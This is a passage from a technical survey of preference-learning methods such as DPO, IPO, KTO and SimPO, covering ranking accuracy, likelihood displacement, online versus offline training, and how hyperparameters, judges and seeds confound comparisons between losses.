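In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They used the policy's own probabilities instead of log-ratios because users get samples from the policy. In the running example, the current policy ranks A and B incorrectly by this measure but correctly by a second version, which divides by length.

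Chen and colleagues found that most of the preference-tuned models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. Accuracy can be low even when training succeeds, because DPO's objective also keeps the policy close to a reference model that may rank the responses in the wrong order. They therefore calculated that perfect training would multiply the reference model's odds in favour of the chosen response by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the share of annotators who prefer that response.

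The reference model puts A 9 nats below B, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy ranks A first only if more than 71% of annotators prefer it. A's quality implies that 57% would, so even perfect training would leave the pair in the wrong order. At β = 0.01, just over 52% would be enough.

The idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the optimal policy orders correctly. The table compares it with the measured accuracy on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. Each idealized figure is the median over a range of values of β.

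| Model | Per token, measured | Per token, ideal | Raw, measured | Raw, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. The raw accuracies are below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because annotators tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower probabilities. The ideal figures may also be too high, which would explain part of the gaps. Their calculation takes the observed share of annotators who preferred a response as the true share, with a value just below one where annotators were unanimous, even though small groups are often unanimous by chance.

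### Why wrong orders survive training

Chen and colleagues also trained three models on Anthropic's dialogues and tracked individual training pairs. In a run with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs by the time validation loss reached its minimum. The loss fell mainly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy did not improve substantially until long after the model had begun to overfit.

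This happens because DPO measures progress relative to the reference model. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is c nats higher than for the chosen one, the policy ranks the two responses correctly exactly when the DPO loss is at most log(1 + e^(−βc)). For A and B, c is 9, so the loss has to fall from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.34. If c were 50, it would have to fall to 0.007.

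DPO's weighting doesn't focus training on these pairs either, because every pair starts with the same weight, whether or not the reference model orders it correctly. By the time the model gives A the same probability as B, the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.29. Long responses are especially difficult because their log-probabilities can differ by more, and the hard pairs in these experiments were much longer than the easy ones.

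If training rarely corrects misranked pairs, it may be better to give them less weight. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this and concentrated on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote better responses with this method than with DPO, as measured by AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, even though training put less weight on correcting their rankings. Some misranked pairs are presumably mislabelled, so the gain could also come from ignoring bad labels, as with KTO's flattened curve.

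Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate by having GPT-4 judge 500 responses at different stages of DPO training. Early on, the two measures rose together. Once the model's weights had moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still improving, so this was not ordinary overfitting. Chen and colleagues found a similar result when they scaled the reference model's part of the loss, and the two measures moved together when the reference model's influence was strong. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

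### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The margin can also grow while the probability of the chosen response falls, as when further training lowers A's log-probability from −60 to −65 and B's from −45 to −70.

| | A | B | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before | −60 | −45 | −0.6 | 1.04 |
| Log-probability after | −65 | −70 | 1.4 | 0.22 |

The loss has fallen by almost 80% and the policy now ranks A above B, but it is about 150 times less likely to write A than before.

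Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for this fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss improves. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. A and B together lose only about 10⁻²⁰ in probability, but displacement matters because the same weight changes affect every response that resembles them.

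To see where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues trained models on single prompts with one-token answers. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Opposed or different answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
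| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

A language model scores each possible next token by comparing a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, with a stored vector for that token. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This can also raise the score of a third token, so training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes".

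To simplify, suppose each vector is a single number for negativity, with 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1, so the step lowers the hidden number, making its meaning less negative. The scores change in proportion to −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". The score for "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both.

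Ren and Sutherland found another way that training can lower the probability of a chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarizes it as a squeezing effect. Pushing down a rejected token raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most. A chosen response whose tokens are not the most likely ones can therefore lose probability along with the rejected response.

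For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. They sum the model's hidden vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on several sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each with a different level of CHES score. Chosen responses gained probability in the low-scoring sets, but lost it in the high-scoring ones, and the losses grew with the score. Edit distance, an indicator suggested in earlier work, did not predict the losses.

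The most serious harm appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from the model itself, marked refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

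### Repairs

One solution is to choose more distinct pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more than that lowered the rates again. Such strict filtering discards at least 85% of the pairs, which is a problem if preference data are scarce.

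Other fixes change the loss. The simplest adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, which SLiC-HF and CPO already included. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also describes DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when training fails to raise the chosen response's probability. In the refusal experiment, adding the supervised loss kept the chosen response's probability from dropping but improved refusal rates less than filtering did. The added loss doesn't make a pair of near-identical refusals more informative.

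*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that displacement should be particularly harmful in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct. This may be one reason why NCA, which uses absolute scores, did best on reasoning tasks. In *BPO*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) report higher accuracy than DPO with a loss that balances the chosen and rejected responses. Average accuracy on several mathematics tests rose from 18.8% with DPO to 28.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 35.0% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

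On the second model, however, IPO reached 43.1%, close to the 43.6% of Cal-DPO, which is designed to stop the chosen response's reward from falling. IPO constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios, so most of the improvement over DPO was possible without a term that fixes the chosen response's probability. Sun and colleagues' lead over IPO is therefore a better guide to what such a term might add.

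A repair can also keep the rejected response from becoming too unlikely, since that response often contains good grammar and partly correct reasoning. In SLIME, Afanasyev and Iov combine a supervised term on the chosen response with a penalty on rejected tokens whose probabilities become very low. They report better results than DPO and SimPO on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used a single random seed and one fixed set of hyperparameters per method, and better tuning of the baselines might change the comparison.

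A stable probability for chosen responses also does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used a length-normalized version of DPO with a supervised term. This largely prevented the chosen responses from losing probability, but performance on tasks outside the training target still declined. Displacement is therefore at most one of the ways preference training causes harm.

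### Responses outside the data

The four responses in the running example have a combined probability of only about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so the policy almost always writes something else. Two policies could assign the same probabilities to all four responses, and so have the same loss under every method that uses only those probabilities, while one writes helpful answers and the other writes gibberish.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyzes a single training step. DPO raises a response's probability when the response wins more often than the policy's current scores imply, and lowers it when the response wins less often. A response that never appears in the data provides no signal, though in a real network its probability can still change as a side effect of training on other texts.

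The KL penalty was supposed to limit these side effects. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual derivation gives the same DPO loss whether the penalty covers all responses or only those in the data.

The policy can lower the restricted penalty by making the responses it covers less likely. With t = π/π_ref, each response contributes π_ref × t log t to the KL divergence, which is lowest when t is 1/e, or about 0.37. Over all possible responses, these contributions can't add up to less than zero. But if the penalty covers only two responses, the policy can reduce it by cutting both to 37% of their reference probabilities and moving the remaining probability to other responses. Pipano and colleagues show that the optimal policy gives every response in the data at most 1/e of its reference probability,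 provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward.

To reduce displacement, Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which replaces t log t with ½(log t)², a function that is lowest at t = 1. The score then becomes β × (π_ref/π) × log(π/π_ref). At β = 0.1, a chosen response that has fallen 3 nats below the reference model scores −6.0 instead of −0.3, so the fall increases the loss much more. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, SquaredPO reduced displacement, but Pipano and colleagues describe its performance only as competitive with DPO's. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often benign outside safety training.

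### Online and offline training

Online training reduces the problem of missing responses by collecting preferences on text that the policy generates. The work on humanline training attributed online training's advantage to human perception, but *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested several explanations that don't involve perception.

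They trained policies with 770 million parameters on four tasks, using the IPO loss for both offline and online training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, instead of people, labelled the original pairs and judged the final policies. The offline policies learned directly from these pairs. For online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then labelled the policy's new responses. Both methods therefore started from the same preference information.

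At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones. Their best win rates were also higher on all four tasks, even though offline training had a hyperparameter search and online training used a single setting. On all tasks, the win rate eventually fell as the policy moved further from the starting model.

Broader coverage alone did not explain the gap. Tang and colleagues saved all the responses and labels from an online run, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. The results barely improved, except on conversations from a public chatbot arena. The shuffled data contained the same texts as the online run, but the policy was no longer trained on each text at the stage when it was likely to generate it. Shuffling the data only slightly did not hurt the results.

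Better responses did not close the gap either. Offline training on pairs written by strong, fully trained online policies improved only slightly on the starting model. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. This seems to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which identifies the quality of the chosen responses as the main factor in DPO's performance. The findings could both be true if higher-quality responses help only when they are reasonably likely under the policy.

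Tang and colleagues found the clearest evidence against the ranking assumption when they used the policies as classifiers. Offline policies ordered 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy also had little relation to win rate. These classification accuracies are based on log-ratios, so they are not directly comparable with the ranking accuracies above.

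Chosen responses from the original data lost probability in every setting, most of all offline. This is less worrying for an online policy, which can replace them with better responses of its own. Tang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, without lowering the probability of the worse one. A gap between online and offline training generally remained, but training on the shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. The order of the data therefore seems to matter mainly for losses that lower the probability of the worse response. Larger policies narrowed the gap only slowly.

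### Learning to judge before learning to write

The advantage of online training is puzzling because labels from a reward model contain no new information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that online and offline training end with the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

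They then compared offline and online DPO on Reddit summaries, using the same starting model, human data and hyperparameters. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post and used a reward model to select the best and worst. Online DPO performed clearly better, and it even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same human preferences.

Several explanations for the gap between online and offline training fit poorly. Yuda Song and colleagues had proved that offline losses need wider data coverage because they don't control the policy outside the data. But Swamy and colleagues note that adding a KL penalty on the policy's own samples to DPO does not fully close the gap. Online training also wasn't simply benefiting from more examples, since nearly tripling the number of prompts brought almost no improvement.

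The reward models' one advantage was that they predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, even though both started from the same model and learned from the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that are optimal under a fairly simple reward, whereas offline DPO has to find the policy directly. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as larger ones.

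If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this and found that online training added at most about one percentage point when summaries were two words long, and nothing when the reward was based on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary.

Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible cause. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. A reward model that isn't given the human-written summary can't reliably predict its wording, and training on its predictions would help little under any theory. Swamy and colleagues get more direct support from Zhang's earlier finding that an explicit preference model accounts for much of the benefit of iterative DPO.

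### What sampling from the policy restores

With on-policy sampling, the responses in each list are ones that a user might receive, as in search. The squared penalty in a loss such as IPO can then serve the same purpose as the KL penalty, because it limits drift in the text that the policy writes.

InfoNCA and NCA assume samples from the reference model, so the match is exact only at the start of training. As the policy changes, developers have to update the reference model to keep the assumption true.

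New samples do not give annotators a shared utility or make majority preferences transitive, and they can worsen the problem of similar responses. Responses sampled from the same policy are often near-copies of each other. The Plackett-Luce model handles near-copies badly, and they also cause displacement. The refusal experiment used responses from the model's own starting version, yet it produced the worst displacement. Running DPO on refusals and answers from various other models avoided it. Swamy and colleagues also sampled from the policy, but they took the best and worst of 25 responses, which probably made their pairs more distinct.

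The reward model can also become less reliable as online training proceeds. Tang and colleagues found that their smaller preference model agreed less with the 11-billion-parameter judge as the policy's responses moved away from the original data. Developers may therefore need human labels for the policy's new responses to keep the reward model's judgments accurate.

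## Do the borrowed theories explain the measured gains?

Most of the earlier experiments compare a new loss with DPO, which usually improves on supervised fine-tuning. DPO's success does not specifically support the Bradley-Terry model from which it was derived, because the same loss, −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), also follows from other theories. It is RankNet's pairwise loss from search ranking, with implicit rewards as the scores. InfoNCA reduces to it for two responses at zero temperature. It is also a human-aware loss, with log σ as the value function and the rejected response as the reference.

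Researchers who started from any of these theories would write the same code and get the same policy. A high win rate for DPO is therefore equally likely under all of them and cannot favour one. By Bayes' rule, a result favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first, so testing between them requires a prediction on which they differ.

| Theory | Distinctive claim | Test |
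|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | Annotators' errors follow a logistic curve | Replace the logistic loss with a hinge or squared loss |
| Search metrics | Mistakes near the top of a list cost more | Change the position discount and keep the lists the same |
| Noise-contrastive estimation | Each score has a correct absolute level | Compare NCA with DPO on the same pairs |
| Prospect theory | People value gains and losses differently around a reference point | Remove the reference point, the curvature or the loss aversion |

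As earlier sections described, Tang and colleagues found little difference between the logistic loss and five others. The full DCG weight performed best in LiPO's ablation, but the ablation did not show why it helps. In KTO's ablations, the flattening of the curve mattered most, and loss aversion hurt performance. The designers of a method usually ran these tests themselves, often with one setting for all versions. Independent comparisons of many losses provide a further check.

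### Pairwise and pointwise losses with equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses on the same preference pairs. They fine-tuned each base model on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, and then trained it with each loss on 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. For most losses they tried at least six values of β and three or four learning rates, then compared the best results.

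ORPO and ASFT, which both use the log-odds as the score, originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and had no β. When Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B first and then applied only ORPO's preference term, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. Adding and tuning a β raised the win rate by another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points. Anyone comparing the original methods with DPO would have mistaken the effects of the training stages and the missing β for effects of the losses.

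The table gives the tuned results for Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, where the fine-tuned starting model scored 2.6%. APO-Zero and Cal-DPO are also variants of DPO.

| Loss | Type | Score | Best β | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | log-ratio | 0.003 | 19.0% |
| IPO | pairwise | log-ratio | 0.001 | 19.1% |
| SimPO | pairwise | per token | 1.0 | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | log-odds | 0.5 | 20.9% |
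| APO-Zero | pointwise | log-ratio | 0.003 | 17.3% |
| NCA | pointwise | log-ratio | 0.0003 | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | log-ratio | 0.0003 | 15.2% |
| ASFT | pointwise | log-odds | 0.1 | 13.5% |

(Cal-DPO also has a pairwise term, but Gorbatovski and colleagues count it as pointwise because it sets a target for each score.)

Every pairwise loss did better than every pointwise loss, and the same was true of Mistral-7B on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The type of score made no consistent difference. ORPO and ASFT give the cleanest comparison because they share a score. With a and b as the scaled log-odds of the chosen and rejected responses, ORPO's preference term is −log σ(a − b) and ASFT's is −log σ(a) − log σ(−b). ASFT's term is an upper bound on ORPO's, by the same inequality that Jung and colleagues used to justify BCO. Replacing the pairwise loss with this bound lowered performance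 by 7 points.

The study did not include KTO, but APO-Zero provides an indirect test of it. APO-Zero's loss, σ(s_rejected) − σ(s_chosen), is the same as KTO's, apart from a constant, when KTO's weights are equal and its reference point is fixed at zero. APO-Zero was the best of the pointwise losses, which fits the finding that a flattened curve helps. It scored 1.7 points below DPO, which is within the margin of error.

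The result for noise-contrastive estimation is less favourable. NCA had its greatest success on UltraInteract, and Gorbatovski and colleagues used its math part to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Pairwise losses matched or exceeded pointwise ones there too. Because all the models had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data, this result supports the suspicion that NCA's earlier lead came partly from having the same effect as supervised fine-tuning.

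The losses were harder to tell apart in other settings. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%, and APO-Zero had the highest. The same model trained on UltraFeedback gave mixed results. The amount of supervised fine-tuning also mattered. ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO when the starting model had been fine-tuned on only 3% of UltraChat.

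Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the pattern by the overall level of the scores for each prompt. In the running example, where A is chosen over B, DPO pushes A's score up and B's down with the same weight of 0.65. A pointwise logistic loss pushes A up by 0.55 and B down by 0.60. Now suppose both scores were 2 higher. DPO's pushes would not change, but the pointwise loss would push A up by only 0.14 and B down by 0.92, so it would mainly lower the overall level for that prompt. They argue that this uses capacity the model could use for pairs it still ranks incorrectly. On an easy task the model has spare capacity, and on a very hard one neither kind of loss improves the model much, so a gap between them appears only on tasks of medium difficulty.

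This is plausible, and toy experiments support it, but which tasks count as intermediate was not defined in advance. The four pointwise losses also have no correction for the level, such as KTO's moving reference point or the shift that helped BCO perform comparably to DPO. The comparison may therefore reflect the missing correction more than a weakness of all pointwise losses.

The losses were tuned in a similar way, but over grids of different sizes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the grids contain 36 combinations of β and learning rate for NCA, 18 for DPO and 7 for SimPO. More attempts raise the best score by luck alone, so the larger grid favoured NCA. NCA still did badly, which strengthens the result. However, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero did best at the lowest learning rate tested and DPO and IPO at the highest, so their true peaks may lie outside the grid. A permutation test of the difference between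 the groups gave p = 0.014. This is 1/70, the smallest p-value the test can give, because there are 70 ways to assign the eight losses to two groups of four.

An advantage for pairwise losses is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, pairwise search losses and InfoNCE, because the normalizing term cancels in all three. It is evidence against the idea that an absolute score improves training on pairs, but it doesn't distinguish among the theories that lead to a score difference.

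### Twenty variants of DPO

Several studies have compared many algorithms. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* covers 16, with extensive hyperparameter sweeps. According to a later study, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 in about 3,500 runs in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, all at a single model size. Their ranking may therefore not hold at other sizes.

In that later study, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on the school math problems in GSM8K. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at 7,473 training problems. All the methods ran in one code base with the same optimizer, data and learning rate. The table gives accuracy on 1,319 test problems. SGRPO is a version of GRPO, the online reinforcement learning method.

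| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | | |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. KTO was 2 points ahead of DPO at the smaller size and almost 4 points behind at the larger. Prospect theory does not imply that its value function should suit a small model better than a large one. The KTO paper had reported a 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K after training on UltraFeedback, so the size of the advantage evidently depends on the conditions.

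Li also trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each, and tested whether any differed from DPO. Because 19 comparisons give chance many opportunities, Li required p < 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. These are some of the results:

| Variant | Mean accuracy | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
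| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.9% | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| FocalPO | 47.0% | −2.7 | 0.17 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | under 0.0001 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes results by about one percentage point and that researchers have been working on the wrong thing. The hinge and logistic losses performed almost equally, as Tang and colleagues also found on summaries.

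The conclusion about the other variants is stronger than the data allow. Li states that the design can detect gains of one point, but DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. With that spread and five runs per method, a variant would need a true advantage of more than seven points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold. ORPO's four-point advantage may well be real. ORPO and DPOP ranked highest, which is at least consistent with the view that likelihood displacement is harmful in mathematics, since ORPO normally includes a supervised term and DPOP is the usual abbreviation for DPO-Positive. Supervised fine-tuning did better still at this size, so the ranking may partly reflect how closely each loss resembles it.

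SimPO's poor result is probably due in part to its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5, so the gradient falls to half its maximum only when the chosen response leads by γ/β = 5 nats per token. In the running example, A leads B by 0.3. Because the required lead is so large, SimPO pushes almost as hard on well-separated pairs as on the others. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best values of β were between 0.5 and 2, and that the best required lead for the larger models was half a nat. Li's β is also far below the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, although Li says that the variants used their published defaults. The same settings did give the best score at 7 billion parameters, so they cannot be bad for every model.

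Part of the reversal at 7 billion parameters also comes from formatting. The main, strict score counts an answer only if it appears in the required format, while a more lenient score looks for a number anywhere in the response. SimPO leads supervised fine-tuning by 9.4 points on the strict score (about 85.8% to 76.4%) but by less than one point on the lenient score (about 80.9% to 80.3%). Formatting has an even larger effect at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model gets 10.7% on the strict score and 62.9% on the lenient one.

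Li ranks model size, which makes a difference of about 50 points, far above the choice of loss. Most of that difference exists before preference training, because the 7-billion-parameter starting model already scores 45 points higher than the 1.5-billion one. A fairer measure is how much each loss adds to the same starting model. At 7 billion parameters, KTO added 4.4 points and SimPO 10.0, so the choice of loss determined more than half of the largest gain. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods in the first table differed by only about half a point on tests outside the training task, which were MATH (a set of harder problems) and three tests of general reasoning.

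The study has one author and tested one model family on one training task, with mostly untuned hyperparameters. The main runs at smaller sizes trained the whole model, but the 7-billion-parameter runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but Li had no full training run at 7 billion for comparison. The results are good evidence that rankings of losses are fragile, but weaker evidence that all losses are equivalent.

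### Learning rate and β

In DPO's derivation, β is the price of moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β should let the policy move further. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that it also changes the speed of training. With h as the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one, the slope of the DPO loss is

−β × σ(−βh)

At the start of training, h is zero and the slope is −β/2, so under plain gradient descent, halving β halves the first step, just as halving the learning rate would.

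To see what happens by the end of training, suppose that progress stops when the slope falls below some small number τ. Setting β × σ(−βh) equal to τ and solving for h gives

h = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1)

If β is 2τ or less, the slope is too small from the beginning and the policy hardly moves. Above that, h rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6τ and then falls. Kruzhilov checked this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, at one learning rate:

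| β | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.075 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per token, in nats | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The policy moved furthest at an intermediate β. The theory behind DPO describes the optimum, but these runs stopped well short of it. Adam, the optimizer most researchers use, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. This hides much of the effect, but the effect reappears at very small β.

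The loss itself can't reveal the difference, because it depends only on the product βh. A policy with h = 100 and β = 0.01 has the same loss, 0.31, as one with h = 50 and β = 0.02, although it has moved twice as far on that pair. Kruzhilov trained the same model on UltraFeedback with two settings that keep β times the learning rate constant, using four seeds for each:

| | β = 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | β = 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
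|---|---|---|
| Final validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 41.5% | 61.4% |

Both columns are ordinary DPO, with the same theory, data and model, and almost the same loss. Their length-corrected win rates differ by about 14 points. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, SimPO led DPO by 5 to 6 points, though with a different judge. A paper that compared two losses, using one of these settings for each, would report a large gain from a change of theory.

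Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β and subtracting a constant. This doesn't change the optimum, but it makes the first step independent of β, so only the learning rate controls it. With matched learning rates, the new version gave nearly the same win rates as the original, as expected. The change makes tuning easier to interpret, and Kruzhilov does not claim that it improves results.

The problem is more serious between losses than within one, because β has a different meaning in each formula. Giving every method the same β is therefore not a proper control. At β = 0.1, the slope of IPO's loss at the start is 1/β = 10, while DPO's is 0.05. The best β for the eight losses on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.0003 to 1.0.

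Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how much tuning matters for DPO alone. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on grids of learning rate and β, then rated the results with Elo scores. These are rescaled Bradley-Terry strengths, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting scored about 295 points above the worst, a win rate of 84.5%. DPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning was 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%. The worst settings left the model below its starting point.

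Settings that worked well for one model also did not reliably work for another size or dataset. The best learning rate tended to fall as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Li used the same rate at every size, so the reversal between small and large models may partly reflect how well each loss works when the rate is too high or too low.

Tuning every loss separately takes a lot of compute. Mahadik and colleagues used about 11,800 GPU-hours on one loss, roughly fifty times as much as Li's whole study used. But they found that the ranking of settings was already informative after 20% to 30% of training, so researchers could use short runs to discard poor settings for each loss and use the remaining compute to repeat the good ones.

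### Length, judges, checkpoints and seeds

A loss can also score higher because of how researchers measure the result. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and losses differ in how they treat length. A loss that makes answers longer scores better with a judge that has this bias, whether or not the theory behind the loss is right.

AlpacaEval 2 corrects for this by estimating how often the judge would prefer each system if the answers were equally long. In Kruzhilov's pair of runs, the correction reduced the gap from 20 points to 14. The correction depends on a statistical model of the judge and removes only the bias that this model captures.

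Mahadik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that judges are also sensitive to the order of the answers and tend to favour text from their own model. They scored the same responses with a Qwen and a Gemma model to see whether the choice of judge changed their conclusions. For policies with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the two judges' rankings of nine settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6 billion parameters the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar in quality. The high agreement for larger policies suggests that those results don't depend on one judge's biases, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share, such as favouring long answers.

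Gains are also hard to interpret when similar models label the training data and judge the results, as GPT-4 models do for UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval 2. A loss that fits the labeling model's preferences more closely will score better on such a benchmark, even if people don't share those preferences.

Tests with a fixed correct answer don't need a judge, but they measure something narrower. In Mahadik and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter runs, the best learning rate for seven such tests combined was five times as high as the best rate for the chat benchmarks. The fixed-answer tests also correlated weakly with each other, averaging between −0.10 and 0.27 depending on model size, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for the chat benchmarks. Someone comparing two losses could therefore find a different winner on each type of test just because each loss was run at a learning rate that suited one type.

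The choice of checkpoint has a similar effect. Losses with steeper slopes move the policy faster, so after the same number of steps one policy may still be improving while another is already past its peak. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss doesn't solve this. When Mahadik and colleagues selected settings this way, the selected settings performed on average about halfway between the best and the worst available, and for the smallest model they performed worst on the chat benchmarks.

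A better method is to plot performance against KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did for their six losses. In similar curves that Gorbatovski and colleagues drew for Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise losses reached higher win rates than pointwise ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The pairwise advantage is therefore less clear than it appears from their best scores.

Li found that repeated runs with different random seeds had mostly produced identical models, because the software that shuffles the training data used its own default seed instead of the one Li set. After fixing this, Li repeated the main runs with 1.5 billion parameters and some of those with 3 billion, but not those with 7 billion, so the reversal rests on results with no measured variation between seeds. At 3 billion parameters, two runs with different seeds gave DPO accuracies of 16.5% and 12.4%, a difference as large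 as most of those between variants.

In the 20-variant experiment, Li reports that 12 variants each ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs, although every variant's accuracy varied from run to run. Identical models should give identical answers under the deterministic decoding Li used, so it is unclear what the reported spread in accuracy measures for those 12 variants.

### Where losses should differ

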